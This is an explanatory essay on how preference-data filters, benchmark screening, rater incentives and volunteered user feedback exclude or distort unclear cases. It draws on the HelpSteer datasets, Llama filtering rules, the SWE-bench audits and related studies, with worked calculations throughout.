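When raters are paid per item, items that take longer lower their hourly earnings. At 50 cents an item, a rater who spends two minutes on each clear item earns $15 an hour. If an unclear item takes four minutes, the rate while working on it falls to $7.50. A rater who reads an item and then skips it may earn nothing for that time. Raters can protect their income by guessing quickly or by skipping an item as soon as it looks difficult.

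Quality checks can add to the pressure. Scale AI tested the raters for Ziegler and colleagues on items where several trusted raters had already agreed, and removed people who did badly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also took its test questions from the items with the highest agreement. Such questions catch people who aren't reading, but they don't reward careful work on unclear items.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a model that makes the difference precise. A rater gives careful attention to a share η of the preference pairs and flips a coin on the rest. For a given pair, the chance that the rater agrees with an expert checker is

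½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers output A, and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 0.95, a careful rater (η = 1) agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a careless one (η = 0) 50%. If both are 0.55, the figures are 50.5% and 50%. A bonus for agreement therefore rewards care on clear pairs and pays almost nothing for it on unclear ones.

Close calls make raters' work more expensive to check. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell good work from bad with reasonable confidence. Most pairs in those three datasets were close calls. The fourth had mostly clear preferences and would need far fewer checks.

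Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some items twice and rewarding them for giving the same judgement both times, which avoids punishing raters for unusual tastes. Their model assumes that a careful rater is equally consistent on every item, but evidence from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests otherwise. Ten people repeated their comparisons of AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Rewarding self-consistency could therefore penalise honest work on unclear items.

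The summarisation project offers some evidence that shortcuts can affect labels. Its trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They didn't observe the raters doing this, and they suggested that the models may also have copied because the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying.

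Data companies have a similar incentive if their customers pay by the label and judge quality by agreement. Each extra vote costs the company money, and a disputed item can make its work look poor. When Scale AI worked for Ziegler and colleagues, it dealt with raters who failed its checks without showing customers the details. Such a company could save money by steering raters towards quick, conventional answers, but there is no direct evidence here that any company did so.

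## Which datasets leave out unclear cases, and for what reasons?

Developers can keep unclear cases out of a dataset by letting raters label them and then deleting the labels. Several developers have published their rules for doing this, some for human labels and others for scores from an AI model. Their reasons include doubtful labels and test tasks that reject correct answers.

### Similar replies in Llama 2 and Llama 3

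For Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models, Meta had people compare pairs of replies and rate how much better the preferred one was: significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta used only pairs from the top two levels to train its reward model and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It discarded the rest as too similar. Meta's account does not give the share of pairs removed or explain why similar pairs were excluded. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that labels for very similar outputs can be noisy and expensive.

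Meta said that its reward-model filter followed Llama 2, the previous generation, but Llama 2's training formula suggests a milder treatment. Llama 2's raters could call a reply "negligibly better" or say they were unsure, and the formula was

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where m grows with the margin and the other symbols are those of the earlier reward-model formula. In one version m was 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. The formula would need no value for unsure pairs if Meta had already deleted them. Llama 2's reward model therefore seems to have learned from close pairs too, with less pressure to push their scores apart.

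Close pairs also became more common as the models improved. Over 14 batches of comparisons for Llama 2, the share of "negligibly better" or unsure ratings rose sharply because raters increasingly had to choose between two good replies. A rule that deletes similar pairs will therefore delete a larger share of the data as models improve.

Another of Meta's filters made benchmark results worse. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each example in its programming data a point for correctness and a point for style, and Meta kept only examples with both points. Results fell mainly because this rule removed too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. The episode shows that a strict quality filter can remove difficult examples along with faulty ones. It doesn't show what happens when close human comparisons are deleted, because these were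 machine-made labels on examples for the model to imitate.

### Disagreement in the HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia's human-labelled HelpSteer datasets have much fuller records. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues had at least three raters mark each chatbot reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If the helpfulness marks differed by more than two points, two more raters marked the reply. The team then kept the three marks that were closest together. If those three still differed by more than two points for either of the two replies to a prompt, the team removed the prompt and both replies from the original release.

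Wang and colleagues illustrate the two steps with invented marks. Five marks of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 average 0.8, but the three closest average 0, so the one stray mark no longer affects the label. If the three closest marks are 1, 2 and 4, the researchers drop the item.

The final filter removed about 10% of the samples. Over all the stages, Nvidia and its data vendor excluded about half of all the annotations, including those from raters they didn't trust. Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer instructions and the removal of outlying ratings, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Some of that rise comes automatically from deleting disagreements. The team filtered the data because they thought noisy labels can confuse a model about what earns a high score. They acknowledged that raters may also differ because of taste, and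 chose the two-point limit as a compromise between clean labels and the amount of data kept.

Keeping only the three closest marks can also hide disagreement between raters. The tenancy reply from the start, rated 4, 4 and 1, would go to two more raters. If they gave it 1 and 2, the three closest marks would be 1, 1 and 2, and the reply would enter the dataset as clearly poor, although two of its five raters thought it good.

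Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published comparisons of the same kind of reply pairs. Raters scored each pair from −3 (first reply much better) to 3 (second reply much better). The scale had no tie option because the team wanted raters to look harder for small differences, but raters could mark both replies as invalid. The team dropped 10% of the pairs because the three closest scores still differed by more than two points. It then dropped 22% of the remaining pairs because their average score rounded to zero, which the team took as a sign of low confidence. The two rules together removed about 30% of the pairs, and agreement between raters (weighted kappa) rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

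The zero-average rule removes pairs where all three raters thought the difference was slight but split two to one over which reply was better. The scale has no zero, and by this stage the scores for each remaining pair differ by at most two points, so raters can favour different replies only if every score is −1 or 1. These are unclear cases, and nothing in the scores suggests that any rater made a mistake.

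Wang and colleagues published the HelpSteer3-Preference pairs whose scores averaged zero, so other developers can use or study them. They didn't train their own reward models on these pairs. They deleted pairs with widely spread scores, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. These are different problems, and the scores alone don't show which one affected a given pair.

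In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters most often called one reply "better" on general, scientific and programming prompts, while their verdicts on multilingual prompts clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, the vendor for the first three groups, may train its raters to give stronger verdicts than Translated, the vendor for the fourth. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would leave less difference between the models' replies. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where verdicts cluster around zero, and the programming prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. If vendors do influence how strong raters' verdicts are, some unclear cases may look clear before anyone applies a filter.

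Even studies of disagreement can exclude evenly split votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on divided votes but discards pairs with an exactly even vote. Three of its four datasets use human votes, and the fourth uses votes from ten reward models.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% in contests between pairs of AI models, which rose to 21.1% when the two models were closely matched. Leaving out ties therefore makes close contests look easier to decide than they are.

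### Wide gaps between machine scores

Many preference datasets contain no human judgements. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 scored several replies to each prompt. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) describes a version that pairs the highest-scored reply with the lowest-scored one. This should favour clear cases, but the gap in scores will still be small when all the replies are about equally good. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, the two scores differ by roughly a point or less.

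Other projects keep only pairs whose scores differ by a minimum amount. In *SPA* (2025), a language model scores its own replies on two goals, and a pair qualifies only if the differences on the two goals add up to a set threshold. The stated purpose is to ensure a meaningful difference. *PaTaRM* (2025) used another model's scores and kept pairs more than two points apart, which left 17,800 pairs for one stage of training. For a later stage, it favoured pairs of medium difficulty. A model judged each pair eight times, and the project kept the pairs that the model judged correctly one to six times.

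In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) chose hard questions but kept only pairs of replies with a clear winner. They selected questions about images on which four AI models disagreed. An automated judge then marked new replies against a checklist written for each question. The winning reply had to meet nearly all the essential criteria, the losing one had to have definite flaws, and their total scores had to differ by more than a set minimum. From the pairs that qualified, the team kept up to four with the widest gaps.

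Training on these pairs raised a model's average on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7. When the team built pairs based only on whether the final answer was correct, the average fell to 75.8. The comparison supports using the detailed checklist, but it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a wide gap.

These filters don't need human raters, so saving on human labels can't be the direct reason for using them. The gap between two machine scores is only a guess at how much better people would find one reply than the other. An automated judge can score a reply much higher because it is longer, even when a tenant finds both replies equally useful.

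### Broken items, rater mistakes and contested items

Filtering is easiest to justify when the item itself is broken, such as a prompt that stops mid-sentence. A label for it would mean little, so deleting it doesn't reduce coverage. When a rater makes a mistake, such as reading the scale upside down, the item may still be good, and the project can correct the label or ask another rater. Careful raters disagree about hard or contested items, but similar items will come up in use, so deleting them makes the dataset less representative.

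A rule that removes pairs on which raters disagree can exclude cases that are unclear for different reasons. Suppose the three closest scores for a pair are −1, 2 and 3. Those same scores could result from a garbled question, a serious error that the first rater missed, or replies that suit different readers.

A reward model can't reliably show which labels are wrong either. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) ran an independent reward model over several preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer, it scored the preferred reply higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the conflicts are probably labelling errors, but others may be the reward model's mistakes, especially in HelpSteer, where most pairs contained replies of similar quality. Conflicts were rarer in a dataset of programming replies, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are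 easy to spot. It is better to inspect conflicting pairs than to delete them automatically.

### SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI built the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it paid reviewers to check whether a correct solution to each task would pass the tests. They found that correct solutions would often fail.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a software library, in which a bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings. An AI model could fix that problem and still fail the hidden test, which required the program to show a warning in wording that the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

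Reviewers checked a random sample of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its bug report was and, separately, on how unfair its tests were. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one reviewer could eliminate a task. Reviewers could also report other serious problems.

Annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague bug reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems, then chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained for the final set. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 33.2% of the final set with the best available supporting software, compared with 16% of the original.

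A task that rejects correct answers can't measure whether a model can write correct code, and a benchmark full of such tasks makes every model look worse than it is. The score on the new set could have been higher because its tasks were easier, so OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a developer would need to complete them. Scores rose within the groups, most clearly among the shorter tasks. A shift towards short tasks wouldn't produce that rise, but removing impossible tasks at every level of difficulty should.

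The filter removed some workable tasks. If the 500 are typical of the 31.7% that passed, GPT-4o's 33.2% success rate on them accounts for about 10.5 points of its original 16% score. The other 5.5 points must come from the discarded tasks, so GPT-4o had solved roughly 8% of those. OpenAI said the process was probably overzealous. Any one of the three reviewers could eliminate a task, so if each wrongly rejects 10% of good tasks, independently of the others, together they reject 27% of them. The benefit is that a faulty task gets through only if all three miss the fault.

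The screening for SWE-bench Verified removed long tasks more often than short ones. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 original tasks, or about 377, would take an experienced developer more than an hour. OpenAI included as many of these as it could, but the final set has only 45. About 12% of the long tasks passed the screening, compared with roughly 37% of the shorter ones. Long tasks may have more faults because they involve more code and tests, or reviewers may have found more to object to. Either way, a score on SWE-bench Verified mostly measures performance on short tasks.

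### The audits of 2026

Many faults remained even after three reviews per task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of a particular solution. One test required a function name that wasn't in the bug report, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't specified in the task. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

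OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 tasks it didn't cover. If no model can solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of contamination. The tasks come from public software projects, so models may have seen the solutions during training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the bug report for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included information about when the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the task description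 left out.

The two faults make each other worse. A model that has never seen the solution can still succeed on a sound task by writing good code, but when a task has an unstated requirement, skill can't make up for the advantage of remembering the solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then examined these, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

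Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. This helps explain how models reached 80.3% on a benchmark where about 30% of tasks were broken. If every broken task had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been about 70%. A filter applied only to tasks that models fail will miss weak tests, because models pass them.

### Does training benefit from small-margin pairs?

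Impossible tasks make a benchmark's score wrong, but a training set can still be useful with some bad labels if it contains enough good ones. Experiments are therefore needed to decide whether to delete close pairs.

HelpSteer2's results suggest that carefully cleaned data can train a better reward model than a larger quantity of ordinary data. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two replies higher, a model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8%. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, an older human-labelled dataset about ten times the size. But HelpSteer2 also used newer replies, better instructions and more raters per item, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deleting items that raters disagreed on.

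Pang and colleagues tested close pairs more directly. They divided UltraFeedback's answer pairs into three groups by the gap between their machine scores, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained the same model on each sample with DPO. The wider the gap, the better the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an automated judge compares its answers to 805 prompts with another model's.

A known weakness of DPO may explain this. DPO rewards a model for widening the difference between its probabilities of writing the winning and losing replies. The model can do this while making both replies less likely, as long as the losing reply's probability falls further. When the two replies share most of their wording, lowering the probability of one easily lowers the other's too.

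Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO for the clearer pairs, then trained the model to imitate the winning reply in each of the 7,387 closest pairs. The model won 14.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Ordinary DPO on all the pairs reached 9.4%, and an existing method that drops difficult pairs reached 8.9%. In a separate test, imitating the winning replies from the close pairs after DPO also gave a higher adjusted win rate than stopping after DPO.

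The gain did not appear on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, where ordinary DPO stayed ahead with the same base model, by 20.4% to 16.6% on one of two measures. When Pang and colleagues extended imitation from the closest tenth of the pairs to the closest half, the adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO's.

Imitation also uses only the text of the winning reply. If both replies in a close pair are good, a model might learn almost as much by imitating the losing one. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping the replies, but weaker evidence that it is worth paying people to choose between them.

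Qi and colleagues found an advantage for difficult pairs under DPO itself. They measured difficulty with a model that had already gone through preference training. For each reply, they divided the probability that this model would write it by the probability that an earlier version of the model would. They used the logarithm of this ratio, multiplied by a constant, as the reply's score. The gap Δ is the winning reply's score minus the losing reply's score.

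Their argument for small gaps comes from the size of the correction that DPO makes. Leaving aside constants, each pair's correction has the weight

σ(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

At Δ = 0 the weight is 0.5, and at Δ = 3 it is about 0.05. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap therefore has very little effect on its training. Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest Δ and trained new reward models on them. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

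| Dataset | Source of labels | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | Machines and people | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Machines | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | Machines | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth every time, but the full dataset still did better in three of four cases. Under DPO, again on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, the selected tenth beat the full dataset on three of the four datasets and practically tied on UltraFeedback. Difficulty doesn't explain all of this, because a random tenth of Skywork also beat the full dataset, by 19.6% to 18.1%.

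The two teams got opposite results using the same dataset, UltraFeedback, the same training method and similar numbers of pairs. They started from different models, but they also defined a difficult pair differently. Pang and colleagues chose pairs whose recorded scores were close. Qi and colleagues ranked pairs by the signed value of Δ, so their selection starts with pairs on which the measuring model most strongly preferred the losing reply.

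The independent reward model in *When Data is the Algorithm* scored the losing reply higher in 20–30% of UltraFeedback's pairs. If Qi and colleagues' measuring model disagreed with the labels about as often, it would have scored the losing reply higher in every pair in their lowest tenth. Some of those labels would be mistakes, but in other cases the label would be right and the model wrong. Neither experiment tested pairs that people had judged almost equal, which are a different kind of unclear case.

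## Which outputs do users and automatic filters put before human judges?

Nvidia deleted pairs of replies that raters had disagreed about, so it knew which pairs were missing. Selection also happens earlier, before any paid rater sees an output. In a consumer app, users decide which replies to rate, and in a labelling project, software may decide which outputs a person should review. If users complain more readily than they praise, their ratings make the system look worse than it is. Software that looks for doubtful items sends people mostly unclear cases, which are the kind that dataset builders remove when they delete disagreements.

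### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Users gain almost nothing by rating a chatbot's reply. A tenant who gets a useful answer about a deposit will probably just close the app, while one who gets a useless answer may rate it out of annoyance or in the hope that the company will fix the problem. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) put the response rate for chatbots in real use at 0.5% to 5% and expect unhappy users to respond more often than happy ones. Their source for the response rate is an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, so both claims are plausible but thinly documented.

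Even a small difference in response rates can badly distort the result. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 replies satisfy the user, and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones respond. The company receives 90 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, which looks like 64% satisfaction instead of 90%. In general,

observed satisfaction = q / (q + κ(1 − q))

where q is the true share of satisfied users and κ is how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to respond. The overall response rate cancels out, so ten times as many clicks would give the same wrong answer more precisely.

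A company that only wants to know whether a new version is better can compare feedback before and after the change, provided that κ, the ratio of the feedback rate on bad outputs to the rate on good ones, stays the same. If a redesign makes complaining easier and κ rises from 5 to 10, an improvement from 90% to 92% good outputs will look like a fall from 64% to 53% in the feedback.

### Correcting for who responds

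The company can't work out κ from the clicks alone. It would also get 90 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down if 64% of replies were satisfactory and all users responded at a rate of 1.4%. The counts would be the same if half the replies were satisfactory, with happy users responding at 1.8% and unhappy ones at 1%.

Morandi and Viswanathan sort conversations into topics, then weight the satisfaction rate in each topic by its share of all conversations, as in the earlier example of short and long replies. This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to respond, so it doesn't help if unhappy tenants click more than happy ones.

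The fuller method therefore adds two guesses, that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. It allows a wide margin around each. A statistical model combines these guesses with the clicks to estimate a range of likely values for q.

Morandi and Viswanathan ran the test with simulated clicks instead of real users. They took 20,000 replies from UltraFeedback and counted a reply as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. They dropped about half of the replies because their software couldn't assign them to a topic. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the raw clicks gave an estimate of 26.2%, topic weighting gave 36.4% and the fuller method gave 54.8%. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, at four strengths of bias.

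| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Raw clicks | Topic weighting | Topics plus guesses about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

In the first row, the correction makes the estimate worse because it adjusts for a bias that isn't there. In 50 simulations at the 10-to-1 setting, the method's 95% range always included the true value, but the range was typically 40 points wide, which is too wide to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

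The guesses also suited the simulation, because the method assumes that satisfied users respond at a rate of 7%, and that was their average rate in the simulation before any differences between topics. A real company would have to find its own figures. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting κ to the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, but this ratio is correct only if half of all users are satisfied. In the example with 90 and 50 clicks, it gives a κ of 0.56 when the true value is 5, and would pull the estimate towards 50% satisfaction instead of 90%.

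Morandi and Viswanathan defend the shortcut for systems that satisfy 30% to 70% of users, a range they consider wider than any commercial product needs. But the real deployment they use to illustrate how serious the problem is had an estimated satisfaction rate of 83%, compared with 34% in its raw feedback. A company would be safer paying people to judge a small random sample of conversations, which they also recommend as a check.

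### Do users skip middling replies?

Morandi and Viswanathan say that the people who rate replies are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, which would mean that middling replies rarely get a rating. Their simulation can't test this because it counts every reply as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

Online product ratings offer a comparison with chatbot feedback, though they aren't evidence about it. They often cluster at five stars and one star, as they would if buyers with mild opinions didn't leave ratings. But many five-star ratings could also mean that most buyers were pleased, and people have more reason to review a product they paid for than a chatbot response they read for free.

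If chatbot users behave this way, the effect could be large. If half of all replies were good, 40% middling and 10% bad, and users rated 2%, 0.5% and 5% of them respectively, middling replies would make up only 12% of the ratings. Many of the missing replies would still be clear cases, so the dataset would cover middling replies less well but would not necessarily lose its unclear cases.

An app that chooses when to ask for feedback depends less on the user's mood. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows two replies to the same question and asks the user to pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nobody checks whether they read both replies. The company can't check this by adding questions with known answers, because the users write the questions.

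Cai and Li propose showing users two replies from different models, one of which is known to be better. Careful users might prefer the better model's reply 70% of the time, while someone who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time. With enough clicks, the company can tell the two kinds of user apart and keep only the careful users' choices. The main version of the method assumes that the better model would win equally often for every careful user, so the company could mistake a careful user with unusual tastes for a careless one.

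### Sending people the doubtful cases

A team with 100,000 outputs and money for 1,000 labels may run a model over all the outputs and ask people to label the 1,000 it is least sure about. This is called uncertainty sampling. For a yes-or-no label, a common measure of doubt is entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to "yes". The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.9 and 0.08 when p is 0.99. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a human label for an item with p at 0.99 will almost certainly confirm the prediction, so the model would learn little from it.

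A confidence threshold applies the same idea to save labour. An automated judge labels everything, the team accepts its high-confidence labels, and people label the rest. Under either method, people mostly see items that are hard for the machine. These overlap only partly with the items that people find unclear, since a model can have low confidence about something obvious to any person.

In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) tested confidence thresholds on search clarifications, the short menus a search engine offers when a query is vague. A search for "iphone screen repair", for example, might bring up "Apple store" and "Mail-in repair". Crowd workers had already rated 1,034 of these menus from 1 to 5 for preference, overall quality, coverage, diversity and the order of the options. Four AI models, including GPT-4o, rated the same menus and gave their confidence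 as a percentage. The system accepted the models' majority rating if their average confidence was high and the four percentages were close together. Otherwise it called for a human rating.

Tavakoli and Zamani used a tenth of the data to set the thresholds. For the preference ratings, people then had to rate only 55% of the remaining items, which reduced human labelling by 45%, or about 41% once the first tenth is included. The final ratings agreed with the crowd's at a weighted kappa of 0.76, while no single model scored above 0.33. For the other four kinds of rating, human labelling fell by 24% to 30%.

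The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because no one made any new ratings. Whenever the system called for a human rating, Tavakoli and Zamani used the crowd's existing one, which was also the answer key, so those ratings were bound to match. The final preference ratings differed from the crowd's on 239 menus, all of which must be among the roughly 465 that the system accepted without review. So more than half of the accepted ratings differed from the crowd's. About three quarters of these mismatches were by one point, and the crowd's rating isn't always right on a matter of taste. But the same calculation gives mismatch rates of 53% to 71% for the other four kinds of rating.

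One weakness is that the system's test for disagreement compares the models' confidence, not their ratings. If four models rated a menu 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with 95% confidence, the menu would pass without review.

When a filter sends only low-confidence items to people, no threshold can catch an error that every model makes with high confidence. Suppose an automated judge overrates long replies and always reports high confidence when it does. Those replies never reach a person, and paying for more labels on low-confidence items won't expose the fault. The team also has to check some of the high-confidence labels, ideally a random sample.

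### Flagging suspect test questions

Software can also direct experts to items that may be broken. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for odd patterns in which models get which questions right. They begin with the common practice of summarising a model's ability by its average score. If that summary is adequate, the chance that model i answers question j correctly should follow the formula

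P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula. An abler model then has a better chance on every question, so success on one question should go with success on the others. A question that weak models answer correctly and strong ones miss doesn't fit, and the method flags it for an expert.

One flagged question, from the school maths problem set GSM8K, asked for the total price of some popsicles and ice creams. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models for writing prices the way the question did. Another flagged question, from a safety test, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks.

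Experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The highest rate of faulty questions in any benchmark was 84% (42 of 50), but this doesn't tell us what share of all the faulty questions the method found. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had identified 88 faulty questions out of 997, Truong and colleagues compared three statistical signals and found that none flagged every faulty question. However, the expert who checked the flagged questions found 16 faulty ones that the earlier reviewers had missed.

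The method requires a varied set of models, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, which can hide a fault. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. If every model gets a question wrong, the method has no pattern to analyse.

*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 questions that all 60 of its models got wrong. Most asked for the "best" or most appropriate answer, which leaves room for argument. One asked which of a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick was a typical input device guaranteed to comply with gaming devices. Others needed specialist knowledge of fields such as casino systems. Someone still has to read the questions to tell which are hard and which are badly written.

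### Tests built from failures

Some researchers choose test questions because models get them wrong. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) grew out of everyday questions that some model had already failed. The team wanted questions that were simple, familiar and shocking for a leading model to miss. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team expanded each starting question into a family of four, making 544 in total. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that leading models fail.

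The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The drop is good evidence that a single try overstates how dependable a model is on these questions. It doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the team deliberately looked for failures.

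A test built from questions a model has missed can greatly overstate its error rate. Suppose a model always gets 9,900 out of 10,000 simple questions right and gets the other 100 wrong half the time, for an error rate of 0.5%. If researchers run the model once and build a test from the 50 or so questions it misses, it will get about half of them wrong when it takes the test. Comparing this model with others on that test would also be unfair to it, because the others may tend to miss different questions.

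The mug question would be a clear case for human raters, so selecting questions that a model fails doesn't necessarily produce unclear cases. The selected questions do tend to include ones with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, applied this selection strictly. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), its organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. The article attributes the models' low scores at the exam's release to this filtering. The reviewers' instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) allowed even questions below graduate level if the model got them wrong.

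Suppose that 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys and that models can answer 85% of the other 970. The filter removes about 825 sound questions and hardly any of the faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to about 17%. The real exam may have a problem of this size in physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined closely. These were text questions requiring several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ elsewhere in the exam.

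*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a milder rule for a set of mathematics questions: at least two of five models had to get each question wrong. Contributors also had to avoid questions that models would miss for trivial reasons, such as mistaking a variable named π for the number. This second requirement reduces one kind of false failure, but a question with a wrong answer key would still pass the filter easily.

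### The selective labels problem

A court learns whether a defendant would commit an offence or miss his hearing only if a judge releases him before trial, so it has only part of the information needed to check the judge's decision. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, the title of a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives lending as another example, since a bank sees repayments only from people it has lent to.

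Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 6 of them commit an offence. A program that would have released all 100 could have a failure rate from 6% to 46%, depending on how many of the 40 jailed defendants would have offended. We can infer little about those 40 from the program's record on the 60, especially if the judge jailed them for good reason.

Liu, Molinari and Velez study how accurate and fair such programs can be when some outcomes are missing. They show that the data are enough to determine this if the outcomes are missing at random, given the recorded facts, and every kind of defendant had some chance of release. The first condition may fail if, for example, a judge jailed a defendant for being drunk in court and left no record of it.

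Reweighting can correct for how AI outputs were selected for human labelling only if selection depends solely on recorded information and every output has some chance of being labelled. Volunteered feedback breaks the first condition when a user's unrecorded satisfaction affects whether they respond. A strict confidence threshold meets the first condition, because the machine's confidence is recorded, but breaks the second, because outputs above the threshold have no chance of a human label. Reweighting can't fix this, because there are no labels from the confident group to weight more heavily.

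Unlike a court, which cannot go back and release a defendant to see what would have happened, an AI developer can pay someone to judge an unlabelled output later, because the output still exists. Later labelling works less well for volunteered feedback. A hired lawyer can say whether a reply about a tenant's deposit was correct, but not whether the tenant was satisfied with it.

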